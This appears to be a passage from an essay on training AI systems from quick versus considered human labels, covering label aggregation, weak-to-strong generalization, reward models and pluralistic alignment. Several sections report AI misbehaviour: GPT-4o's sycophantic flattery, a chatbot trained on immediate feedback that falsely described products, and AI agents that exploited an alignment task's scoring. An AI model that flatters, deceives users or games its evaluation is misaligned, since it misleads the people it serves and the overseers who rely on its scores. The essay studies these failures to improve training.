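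Later work gives models a larger role. *EVADE* (2025) uses language models both to generate explanations for labels and to validate them, which would remove the slowest step for human annotators. But a model's explanation of a label may not be the reason the person chose it. The model can produce a plausible argument for a label that someone clicked by mistake, or miss the argument that a careful annotator had in mind.

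*Humans Hallucinate Too* (2025) addresses emotion and morality, where people often have good reasons to disagree. The researchers show a model labelled examples that include the item in question, then ask it to label that item. The model could copy the label from the prompt, so if it gives a different one, the researchers take this as evidence of an error and use the model's label instead. They report that human evaluations support the corrections.

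The model may replace a sincere minority view as if it were an error. If most people find a joke harmless and one person has a good reason to find it cruel, the model may replace her label for the same reason that it would replace a wrong click. It would be safer to send the flagged labels back to the people who gave them and ask for their reasons. Their answers would also show how often the model had replaced a view that somebody still held.

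Models now produce many labels, and *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) is about separating the errors in those labels into types. A developer who uses a model for considered labels will need to sort its mistakes in much the same way as human judges' mistakes.

Better models won't remove one limitation of the tests. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error only if the people who gave it later reject it. In their dataset, 92 of the explanations for "neutral" labels were upheld by their writers but rejected by most of the other annotators. Some of these may be mistakes that their writers still believe, as people do when they have reasoned their way to a wrong answer. A detector that flagged those labels would lose points even if the labels were wrong.

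## Training when one of the two judgments is mistaken

An annotator can reason her way to a wrong answer and still stand by it a month later. A developer who trains a model on her considered labels has to decide whether the model should learn to give that answer too.

Which label to train on depends on what the system is meant to predict. The target may be the judge's answer after reflection (s in the earlier notation) or the correct answer (c), with the considered label used as evidence about c. The 2018 project scored its models on predicting s. The two targets give the same training label for a corrected error but different labels for an introduced error.

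| Change | Quick answer | Considered answer | Label if the target is the judge | Label if the target is the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected error: your place after you overtake the runner in second | First | Second | Second | Second |
| Introduced error: whether 97 is prime | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Each target is useful for a different purpose. An author who wants to know how a referee will rate her paper needs a prediction of that rating, including the effect of any mistakes the referee makes. If she wants to know whether her proof works, predicting a mistaken referee's judgment won't help her.

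### Always using the considered label

The simplest policy is to train on the considered label wherever there is one. The developer then doesn't have to sort changes into kinds, which is hard to do without an answer key. Using the considered label also respects the judge, who had time to think. A developer who goes back to her earlier answer is claiming to know better than she does. Somebody would also have to decide which considered labels to overrule, and that person could be wrong too, or could favour answers he likes.

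The policy also does well on average wherever reflection helps. In the 1,000-question example, it gives the developer 90 more correct labels than the quick answers would.

But it also means the model will learn from the 50 introduced errors. These would do limited harm if they were scattered at random, but if they are concentrated in one type of question, such as recognising faces after describing them, the model can learn the mistake as a pattern and repeat it on every new question of that type.

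The argument from respect is weaker than it seems, because most people making these judgments are trying to be right. A woman who made a mistake in long division would probably want to know, so respect is a reason to send the question back to her rather than preserve the mistake. Some ways of checking an answer are also hard to object to. For example, people can accept a calculator's answer about 97 without trusting the developer's opinions.

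The considered label is therefore a sensible default when the developer knows nothing about the type of question. The developer has good reason to depart from it if reflection lowers accuracy on a sample of that type with known answers. Overruling individual answers because they look wrong is much riskier.

### Quick mistakes that most people share

When reflection corrects errors, the developer wants the considered labels but mostly has quick ones. Collecting more quick labels removes only some of the errors. Suppose each judge's estimate is off by a shared amount b plus an independent slip with variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of n estimates is

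$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Suppose hurried answers to the bat-and-ball problem average 10 cents, which is 5 cents too high, with a standard deviation of 2 cents. A single answer has an expected squared error of 25 + 4 = 29. The average of a thousand independent answers has an expected squared error of 25 + 0.004 = 25.004. Averaging removes almost all of the random error but leaves the shared error unchanged, and the developer may trust the wrong answer more because a thousand people agree.

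A model has the same difficulty, since ordinary training pushes it towards the most common label. If 99 of every 100 labels on some type of question are quick, and 80% of the quick labels and 30% of the considered ones are wrong, then 79.5% of all the labels are wrong. The considered labels hardly matter unless the developer marks them as considered or gives them more weight.

An invented example shows what a developer can do instead. He has quick labels for 10,200 recorded lectures and picks 200 lectures at random for judges to research properly. We assume for now that every change the judges make to a quick label corrects an error.

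| | Considered: useful | Considered: not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick: useful | 110 | 34 | 144 |
| Quick: not useful | 4 | 52 | 56 |
| Total | 114 | 86 | 200 |

The developer can learn a map from quick answers to considered ones. Of the 144 lectures that people quickly called useful, 76% stayed useful after research, so a map based on the quick label alone would leave every label as it was. He needs another feature that helps identify the lectures people misjudged. Suppose 40 of the 144 named no sources, and 30 of the 34 changes occurred among those 40. A quick "useful" for a lecture without sources then has a 25% chance of remaining "useful" after research, so the map should change it to "not useful". In the sample, this rule cuts the disagreements with the considered labels from 38 to 18. It would probably do a little worse on new lectures, because the developer chose the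 rule after looking at these ones.

He can also collect more considered labels where quick ones are often wrong. Another 500 considered labels would reveal about 95 changed judgments if he chose lectures at random, and about 375 if he chose only lectures that named no sources and that people had quickly judged useful. He should still collect a few for other lectures, or he will never find a second kind that people misjudge at first.

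### Correcting an average with a few considered labels

Sometimes the developer only needs a total, such as the share of lectures that judges would call useful after research. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to estimate it from many cheap predictions and a few trusted measurements. They had a machine-learning model's predictions in mind, but quick labels can play the same part. Let there be N items with only a quick label and n items with both, and write 1 for "useful" and 0 for "not useful". The estimate is

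$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - s_j\right)$$

The first term is the average quick label. The second, which the researchers call the rectifier, measures how far quick labels overshoot considered ones on the items that have both. A 95% interval for the answer is

$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f-s}}{n} + \frac{\hat{\sigma}^2_{f}}{N}}$$

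where the two variances are those of the difference f − s and of the quick labels.

Suppose people quickly called 70% of the other 10,000 lectures useful. In the sample of 200, the quick labels overcounted useful lectures by 30, or 15 percentage points, so the estimate is 70 − 15 = 55%, give or take 5.7 points. The 200 considered labels alone would give 57%, give or take 6.9 points. Adding the quick labels makes the estimate as precise as one from about 285 considered labels, and subtracting the 15 points keeps the shared mistake from distorting it.

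The method needs the 200 lectures to be a random sample from the same population as the rest. If the developer added the 500 labels he aimed at lectures without sources and didn't adjust for that selection, the rectifier would be far too large. The predictions must also be independent of the trusted labels. Quick labels meet this condition if people give them before doing any research. If the developer fits a map to the same 200 lectures, its predictions break the condition, so the map will look more accurate on those lectures than it is. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic, 2023) describes a variant for developers who must also use their few trusted labels to train the predictor.

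*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor quick labels fail to improve precision but leave the interval valid, though in the basic formula they can widen it. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a version that multiplies every quick label by a weight λ. When λ is 0, the estimate ignores the quick labels, and when λ is 1, the formula is the basic one above. With a well-chosen λ, the variance should be no higher than with considered labels alone.

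That guarantee depends on having enough considered labels to choose λ well. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out when the tuned version beats trusted labels alone. For data that follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the cheap and trusted labels must be at least

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

which is 0.2 with 27 trusted labels and 0.1 with 102. In the lecture example the correlation is about 0.63. The rule is only a rough guide there, because yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed, but the quick labels would have to be very poor to be useless.

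A developer can also calculate in advance how many considered labels to collect. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for this and warns that people who plan as if predictions were trusted labels will collect too few considered ones.

Prediction-powered inference corrects averages and the coefficients of simple statistical models, but it doesn't identify which of the 7,000 lectures quickly judged "useful" are bad. It also corrects the estimate towards the considered labels, even when they are wrong. If judges had wrongly rejected good lectures on reflection, the rectifier would add that error to the estimate for all 10,000, and the narrow confidence interval would make the estimate look reliable.

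### Weak teachers and strong students

A capable model may already know that the ball costs 5 cents. Its developer could then hope that it will learn from quick labels what the task is, without learning the judges' mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a version of this hope at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

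$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student trained on weak labels} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student with correct labels 80%, it has recovered 75% of the gap.

Students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest teacher and largest student. The task in the study most like predicting human judgments was predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, and on that task students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

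Students also copied their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between the models was wide, accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues found that stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more percentage points of the performance gap on that task, and 15 more on the language tasks. They could find that moment only by checking against correct labels, so they didn't count this as a solution. But a developer with a few hundred considered labels could use them to decide when to stop training.

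Larger students agreed with their teachers' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which is encouraging. But human mistakes may be easier to copy. Burns and colleagues note that future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave, while the students in their experiments may have learned little about how small models err. The training data of a model trained on internet text includes the answer "10 cents" many times, along with explanations of why people give it.

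These models are now old, and later methods recover much more. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use trusted labels from one dataset to train a filter that estimates whether each of a weak teacher's answers is right. They then train the student only on the answers the filter rates highest. In one comparison on multiple-choice questions, the teacher scored 43.1% and the student scored 73.8% before training.

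| Labels used to train the student | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak labels chosen at random | 74.7% |
| Weak labels chosen by the filter | 80.9% |
| Correct labels | 81.2% |

The filter worked on new datasets with the same format, but less well when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also uses the teacher's internal activations, which a developer can't read when the teacher is a person. The developer would have to use weaker signs, such as response time and stated confidence, and stated confidence wouldn't identify people who are sure that the answer to the bat-and-ball problem is 10 cents.

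Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports an even larger gain. Two human researchers spent a week on the problem with a pair of small models and recovered 23% of the gap. AI agents then reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But Anthropic says the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production. The 97% is therefore better evidence about that one test than about training on human labels.

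Theoretical work helps explain why results vary so much. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) argues that a weak teacher's usefulness depends on which of its errors the student picks up, so two equally accurate teachers can differ greatly in how useful they are to the same student. Quick labels that are right 70% of the time with scattered errors could be better training data than labels that are right 80% of the time but share one tempting mistake. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses checking whether the strong model can already answer correctly before relying on the weak label. It surely can on the bat-and-ball problem, but it is much less certain that it can predict which lecture will help a particular student.

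### Short-term approval and GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreeable replies, and believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

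Before release, some expert testers who had spent considerable time with the model also told OpenAI that its behaviour felt slightly off. But evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

This resembles the failure Evans warned of in 2017, in which systems optimise signals that are easy to collect. But it is only partial evidence that quick ratings were mistaken. OpenAI changed several things at once and doesn't say how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't report asking users who clicked thumbs-up whether they still approved a week later, so nobody can tell how many of those ratings were errors by the users' own standards.

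### Feedback after the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, asked the same people twice. They built a simulated shop in which a chatbot could see every product's features but the shopper could not. A shopper who needed a television with 8K resolution, for example, would have to ask the chatbot which ones had it.

Researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given straight after the conversation, and another on feedback given in hindsight, after the shopper had bought something and found out whether it met the requirement. In training, a large language model played the shopper and the judge, and simulated the outcomes. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained on hindsight feedback truthfully said that none of the televisions did.

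The researchers then had 200 people use the two chatbots. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether the purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it. The researchers also scored each decision, giving 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum was 1.

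| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer either chatbot. On average, people who used the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

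The later rating was better because people had learned a fact, not because they had thought for longer. A shopper who spent five hours reflecting on a false claim about resolution would probably still have been satisfied. This gives developers a reason to delay the question until the outcome is known, or to simulate the outcome if waiting would take too long. The simulation can contain mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that these do little to encourage deception, because they don't depend on what the chatbot tells the shopper.

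Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, point out that people already consider likely outcomes when they state a preference. Their proposed training method treats preferences this way. It may interpret honest forecasts better, but it can't correct a forecast based on the chatbot's own false claim, which is the problem hindsight feedback addresses.

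### When more considered labels make matters worse

If reflection introduces the error, a developer who follows the advice so far will spend money to make the data worse. Suppose considered judges are right only 40% of the time on some type of yes-or-no question, because thinking leads most of them to the same plausible mistake. The developer collects labels from 101 judges and takes the majority answer. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right with probability

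$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.4^{k}\,0.6^{101-k} \approx 0.02$$

Suppose quick judges are right 60% of the time on the same questions.

| Judges | Majority right, considered labels | Majority right, quick labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 35% | 65% |
| 11 | 25% | 75% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

A vote strengthens whichever answer is more common, so it makes the quick labels more accurate and the considered ones much less accurate, even though the considered ones cost far more. The developer could not detect the error from the votes, which would typically split about 61 people to 40 and look like a clear result.

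Real judges aren't independent in this way. Nearly all of them might get the same 40% of the questions right and the other 60% wrong. The majority would then be right about 40% of the time, however many judges there were. Adding more labels would no longer make the data worse, but it wouldn't help either, and the near-unanimous votes would look even more trustworthy.

### Keeping both answers

The easiest precaution is to keep the quick label when adding the considered one. A developer who overwrites the quick label can't recover the right answers that people abandoned on reflection.

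He can't tell from the two labels alone which to use, but he can use a small answer key to choose between them for a whole type of question. Suppose 100 of the 900 questions in the earlier example belong to a type on which the quick labels are right 60 times and the considered ones 40 times. If he uses quick labels for that type and considered labels for the rest, he gets 740 right, compared with 720 if he uses considered labels throughout. To reach 770, he would have to know which label was better on every question.

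The developer wouldn't need a large answer key to notice the problem. If reflection introduces 30 errors and corrects 10 in every 100 questions of this type, a key covering 50 such questions should contain about 15 introduced errors and 5 corrected ones. If introduced and corrected errors were equally common, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 4% of the time. That is reasonable evidence for one type of question, but a developer who checks 25 types should expect about one such result by chance.

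If the answers are numbers, he can also average them. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked them without warning to guess again, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either one. An immediate second guess gave roughly a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and a guess three weeks later gave roughly a third. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, got a larger benefit by telling people to assume that their first estimate was wrong and think about why before estimating again.

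The arithmetic explains why this works. If the two answers have errors e<sub>1</sub> and e<sub>2</sub>, the squared error of their average is

$$\left(\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{e_1^2+e_2^2}{2} - \frac{(e_1-e_2)^2}{4}$$

Averaging the two judgments therefore gives a lower expected squared error than choosing one at random whenever they differ. Suppose a woman gives a true statement an 80% chance at first and 40% after reflection. Her squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, so choosing at random gives an expected error of 0.20, while the average answer of 60% has an error of 0.16. Averaging reduces an introduced error, but it also undoes part of every correction. Someone who changes her answer from 10 cents to 5 has solved the bat-and-ball problem, but averaging her answers gives 7.5 cents, which is wrong and which she never believed.

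### Preventing and checking introduced errors

A developer who knows how reflection introduces errors can try to prevent them. For example, judges who match faces can choose before they describe anything, and judges of video footage can watch it only at normal speed. A general time limit would also prevent some introduced errors, but in most of the experiments described earlier it would prevent more corrections than errors.

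Asking people why they changed their answer gives a reviewer reasoning to check. But giving reasons can itself lead people to abandon good answers, so the request should come after they submit the final label.

Outcomes are a better check where they exist. The developer can compare the quick and considered labels with the final score of a basketball game, or with a blood test when a nurse suspects an infection, and see which labels were right more often. He needs many cases, because a sound forecast is sometimes wrong. He may also see outcomes only for the options that people chose. A bank learns whether the applicants it accepted repaid their loans, but not whether the ones it rejected would have. If loan officers reflected longest on the applicants they rejected, the bank would have very little evidence of whether that reflection helped.

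### Models that reflect only when unsure

Some recent reward models, which predict which of two replies people will prefer and so guide the training of other models, also have a quick and a considered judgment. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAMEL*, built one that first gives a verdict in a single token, A or B. It then measures its confidence by the gap between the log probabilities of the two verdicts:

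$$c(x) = \left|\log P(A \mid x) - \log P(B \mid x)\right|$$

If c is at least 5, meaning the model considers one verdict about 148 times as likely as the other, or more, the first verdict stands. Otherwise the model writes a short reflection and gives a second verdict. To teach the model to revise a mistaken first verdict, the researchers trained it on each example twice, once with A as the forced first verdict and once with B, and rewarded only the final verdict.

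| | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reflects | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% |
| Reflects when unsure | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% |
| Always reflects | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% |

Reflecting only when unsure brought most of the benefit for much less computation. Reflection did not always help, although the researchers describe it as helpful across all the versions they tested. In a version trained without the forced first verdicts, it raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 62.9% to 74.2% but lowered it on RewardBench from 91.2% to 90.0%, where it must have introduced more errors than it corrected, at least by that benchmark's scoring.

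In training and testing, a verdict counts as correct if it matches the recorded preference. Some training labels have a firmer basis, such as those for pairs in which one program works and the other contains a deliberate fault. For an ordinary chat reply, the label may be somebody's quick preference. If that person liked a flattering reply, and the model changes its verdict after its reflection identifies the flattery, training will penalize the change.

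*ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption in a different design. Its model writes eight analyses of every pair, compares seven of them with the one it was most confident in, and takes a vote among those it judges better. It learns to judge analyses from pairs of analyses in which only one led to the recorded preference. The method raised a small model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 72.7% to 76.4%. But if the recorded preference is wrong, the model learns to favour the analysis that reached the wrong answer.

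The considered labels were right on 720 of the 900 questions with correct answers. A model that always gave the correct answer would score 80% against these labels, while one that reproduced every label, including the judge's mistakes, would score 100%. A developer who chose the model with the higher score would therefore choose the one that repeats the mistakes.

Reflecting only when unsure also works only if the model is unsure when it is mistaken. Zhu and colleagues found that this was generally true of their model, whose accuracy rose steadily with its confidence. But they measured accuracy against the same labels, so a confident mistake that also appeared in the labels would count as correct. A model that had learned from quick labels to answer "10 cents" confidently would never reflect on that answer. To find such mistakes, a developer would have to make the model reconsider a random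 sample of its confident verdicts and check the ones it changed against known answers.

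## Training when the question is contested

Developers can find a model's confident mistakes by checking its answers against known ones, but a contested question has no known answer. If a developer trains a model on such a question in the usual way, the model still learns a single answer, which depends partly on the training method.

### One number for two populations

Suppose people answer the question "Is it wrong to eat meat?" with a number from 0 (certainly not) to 1 (certainly), and a model has to predict everyone's answer y with the same number m. Its expected squared error is

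$$E\left[(y-m)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\bar{y}-m)^2$$

where ȳ is the average answer. The model can't change the variance, so it does best by predicting the average. In one town everybody is unsure and answers 0.5. In another, half the people answer 0 and half answer 1.

| Town | Best single prediction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 |
| Half certain of yes, half certain of no | 0.5 | ½(1 − 0.5)² + ½(0 − 0.5)² = 0.25 |

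The prediction is exactly right for everyone in the first town but for nobody in the second. A town council would need to know the difference, because people who are unsure may want more information, while those certain of opposite answers may need a compromise. The loss differs between the two towns, but the developer will notice only if he has several people's answers to the same question and looks at that question separately.

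Split ratings are common in the data used to train language models. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined repeated ratings from HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people score replies from 0 to 4. About 24% of replies received both low and high scores for helpfulness, and the share was the same for correctness. Facts should settle many disagreements about correctness, so a split doesn't prove that a question is contested.

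Comparisons hide the same difference. In the standard model, the probability that a judge prefers reply a to reply b depends on their scores:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}}$$

If 80% of judges prefer a to b, the best-fitting scores differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. They would differ by the same amount if every judge preferred a but chose b by accident a fifth of the time. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out, disagreement only shrinks the gap between the scores.

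Ratings and comparisons can also lead to opposite answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. Suppose that a reply about the grants is worth 1 point less than another reply to each of 80 richer students, and 20 points more to each of 20 poorer ones. The average gain is

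$$\frac{20 \times 20 - 80 \times 1}{100} = 3.2$$

so a model trained on ratings would mention the grants. A model trained on comparisons would leave them out, because 80% of students prefer the other reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparison training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by the average share of comparisons it wins. This rule gives the poorer students' strong need too little weight here. But the researchers also warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

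### Training on the whole distribution

A developer can instead train the model to predict the label distribution, which is the share of judges who give each answer. If p<sub>k</sub> is the share who chose answer k and q<sub>k</sub> is the model's prediction of that share, the usual loss is the cross-entropy:

$$L = -\sum_k p_k \ln q_k$$

The training loss is lowest when the predicted share for each label equals the share of judges who chose it. For example, if two of three judges call a post hateful and the third calls it offensive, the loss is lowest when the model assigns two-thirds to hateful and one-third to offensive.

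| Prediction (hateful, offensive) | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the label distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 10% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| 67%, 33% | 0.41 | 0.64 |

Training on the distribution of labels favours the accurate prediction, but taking a majority vote first makes training favour the overconfident one. Training on the three labels separately, without a vote, would give the same average loss and the same best prediction as training on the distribution.

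A distribution of answers distinguishes the two towns only if people can say they are unsure. Given the options "no", "unsure" and "yes", everyone in the first town chooses "unsure", while half of the second town chooses "no" and half chooses "yes". If people must choose yes or no, and those who are unsure toss a coin, both towns split evenly.

For numerical scores, a model can predict a curve. One version from Siththaranjan and colleagues predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each reply, with this loss when a judge prefers a to b:

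$$-\ln \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how wide the curves should be. A bell curve also has only one peak, so if half the judges give a reply 0 and half give it 4, the curve peaks at 2, even though no judge gave that score.

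Wang and colleagues avoid the single peak by using a diffusion model, which turns random noise into sample scores and can produce a curve of any shape. The sample scores formed separate clusters for 63% of replies that received both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of replies whose human ratings differed by at most one point. Separate clusters are therefore only weak evidence that people disagree about a particular reply.

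The 2025 Learning with Disagreements competition tested many such methods on four datasets, covering sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one statement follows from another. Teams predicted the label distribution for each item, the label each person gave, or both. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The organisers stopped scoring distributions by cross-entropy because it can be counterintuitive. For example, a perfect prediction scores 0 when judges are unanimous but 0.69 when they split evenly between two answers. The new scores measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions, which is always 0 for a perfect prediction.

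On irony, the best team's predicted shares were off by about 21 percentage points on average, compared with 26 for a baseline that always predicted the most common distribution. Much of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because only about five people judged each item. If 30% of all possible judges would find a reply ironic, the share in a random group of five would differ from 30% by about 17 points on average.

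Individual labels were hard to predict too. The best team got 28.9% of the irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for the baseline, and was the only team to do significantly better than the baseline. On the dataset about whether one statement follows from another, the lowest error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the baseline. But the same four people had labelled every item in that dataset, and the leading teams gave their models the written explanations, which can come close to stating the label.

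### A prediction for each judge

The top three teams overall in the competition built their label distributions from predictions about individuals. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, came second by showing a language model examples of each person's earlier labels. The winning team found that such examples helped a great deal and demographic details hardly mattered, although another team's smaller model did benefit from nationality and ethnicity. Everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well these methods predict the labels of new people.

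A developer who predicts individuals' judgments, rather than only their distribution, can also see who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) used such predictions in *Jury Learning* to let developers choose whose judgment a system follows. The researchers trained a model on 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model learned to predict each person's rating from the comment, the person's identity and the groups they belonged to.

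A developer then specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The program draws many juries that fit this description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and reports the median of those averages. When 18 online community moderators specified juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted one combined rating.

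These jurors never read the new comment, and most had rated only about 20 others. The jury also returns a single verdict. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can choose one of several acceptable answers as the target. Jury learning at least requires the developer to decide openly whose views count, which under a majority vote depends on who happened to label the data.

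*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three ways to train a classifier on posts that three people had each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The third classifier made a separate prediction for each of 106 annotators and averaged the predictions.

| Trained on | Accuracy where annotators agreed | Accuracy where they disagreed | Average confidence when wrong about "hateful or offensive" |
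|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Label distributions | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Each annotator's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes in training can't fix the labels, and propose that annotators use a graded scale of harm instead. But accuracy is a poor test of the second and third methods, because it counts only one label per post as right. A method scores no higher for predicting that a third of the judges would choose another label. The fall in confidence is an improvement, because a system can pass a post to a person when its confidence is low.

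Many datasets don't record who gave which label. For these, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains several reward models together. For every pair of replies, it aims to match the weighted share of models that prefer one reply to the share of people who do. The paper proves that the number of models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the accepted average squared error. In its experiments, the sets of models matched people's preferences better than the best possible single reward model.

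However, the sets may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of the judges prefer the blunter reply about a job application, and half prefer the blunter reply about a divorce. The same half might prefer bluntness on both topics, or each judge might prefer it on only one. The shares are the same in both cases, so no method could recover the groups from the shares alone.

### Three forms of pluralism

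Once a system can represent several answers, its developer must decide what the system should do with them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three possibilities. The first is named after the Overton window, the range of political views that a society considers acceptable.

| Form | How the system treats "Is it wrong to eat meat?" | Suitable use | Main difficulty |
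|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Advice | Deciding which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective, such as a Buddhist one | Personal assistants | Stereotyping the people who hold that perspective |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Simulating a survey | Choosing the population, and repeating its harmful views |

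A system that suits one use may fail at another. If 70% of a population eats meat without qualms, a distributional system will give that answer to 70% of users and different answers to the rest, which matches the population but makes for poor advice. Halpern and colleagues point out that one set of reward models can support all three forms. A developer can train one chatbot on each reward model, then show all the chatbots' replies, pick the one that fits the user's stated preferences, or draw one at random according to its weight.

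Ordinary alignment training may make distributional pluralism worse. Sorensen and colleagues compared language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers, before and after the training. For one version of Google's Gemma model, the distance from the answers of people in the United States rose from 0.36 to 0.52, where 0 is a perfect match. Most of the other models they tested also moved further away, but all of these models are now old.

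More recent work has made the other two forms easier to build or test. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one small model to present a range of views, whereas an earlier system needed several models and another to summarise their answers. For steerable systems, *Whose Alignment?* (2026) reports that models with similar accuracy on an organisation's decisions can differ greatly in how well they follow its reasoning. A model that matches a hospital's past decisions for the wrong reasons may fail on a new kind of case, so a developer should test the reasons as well as the answers.

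### Which of a person's answers to follow

Even a steerable system that follows one woman's perspective has to choose between her answers when they differ. Suppose she must give a kidney to one of two patients. She immediately picks the younger one, then thinks about fairness and switches to the one who has waited longer. Keswani and colleagues ask whether a system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination, or neither.

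The case for the later answer is that she endorses it now. She remembers her first answer, has since thought of a reason against it, and will be affected by what the system does next.

But her later answer may depend on the order in which she thought of things. If she had considered waiting time first and then how many years each patient would gain, she might have chosen the younger patient. In the trolley experiments, order changed people's ratings even when they took time to reflect. If a change of order would reverse her answer, the developer can learn from the label which consideration came last, but very little about how she weighs the two.

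The earlier answer deserves more weight if she was tired when she gave the later one and had stopped considering all the facts.

A developer could also keep both answers and record her as split between the two patients. This accurately describes someone who wavers, and it helps a model predict her answers. But only one patient can receive the kidney, so a system acting for her would still have to ask which one she chooses.

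Sometimes neither the quick answer nor the considered one is worth training on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect stable preferences, some reflect preferences that people form while answering, and some reflect no preference. Keswani and colleagues suggest showing more cases to people whose preferences are still unformed, and waiting until those preferences settle.

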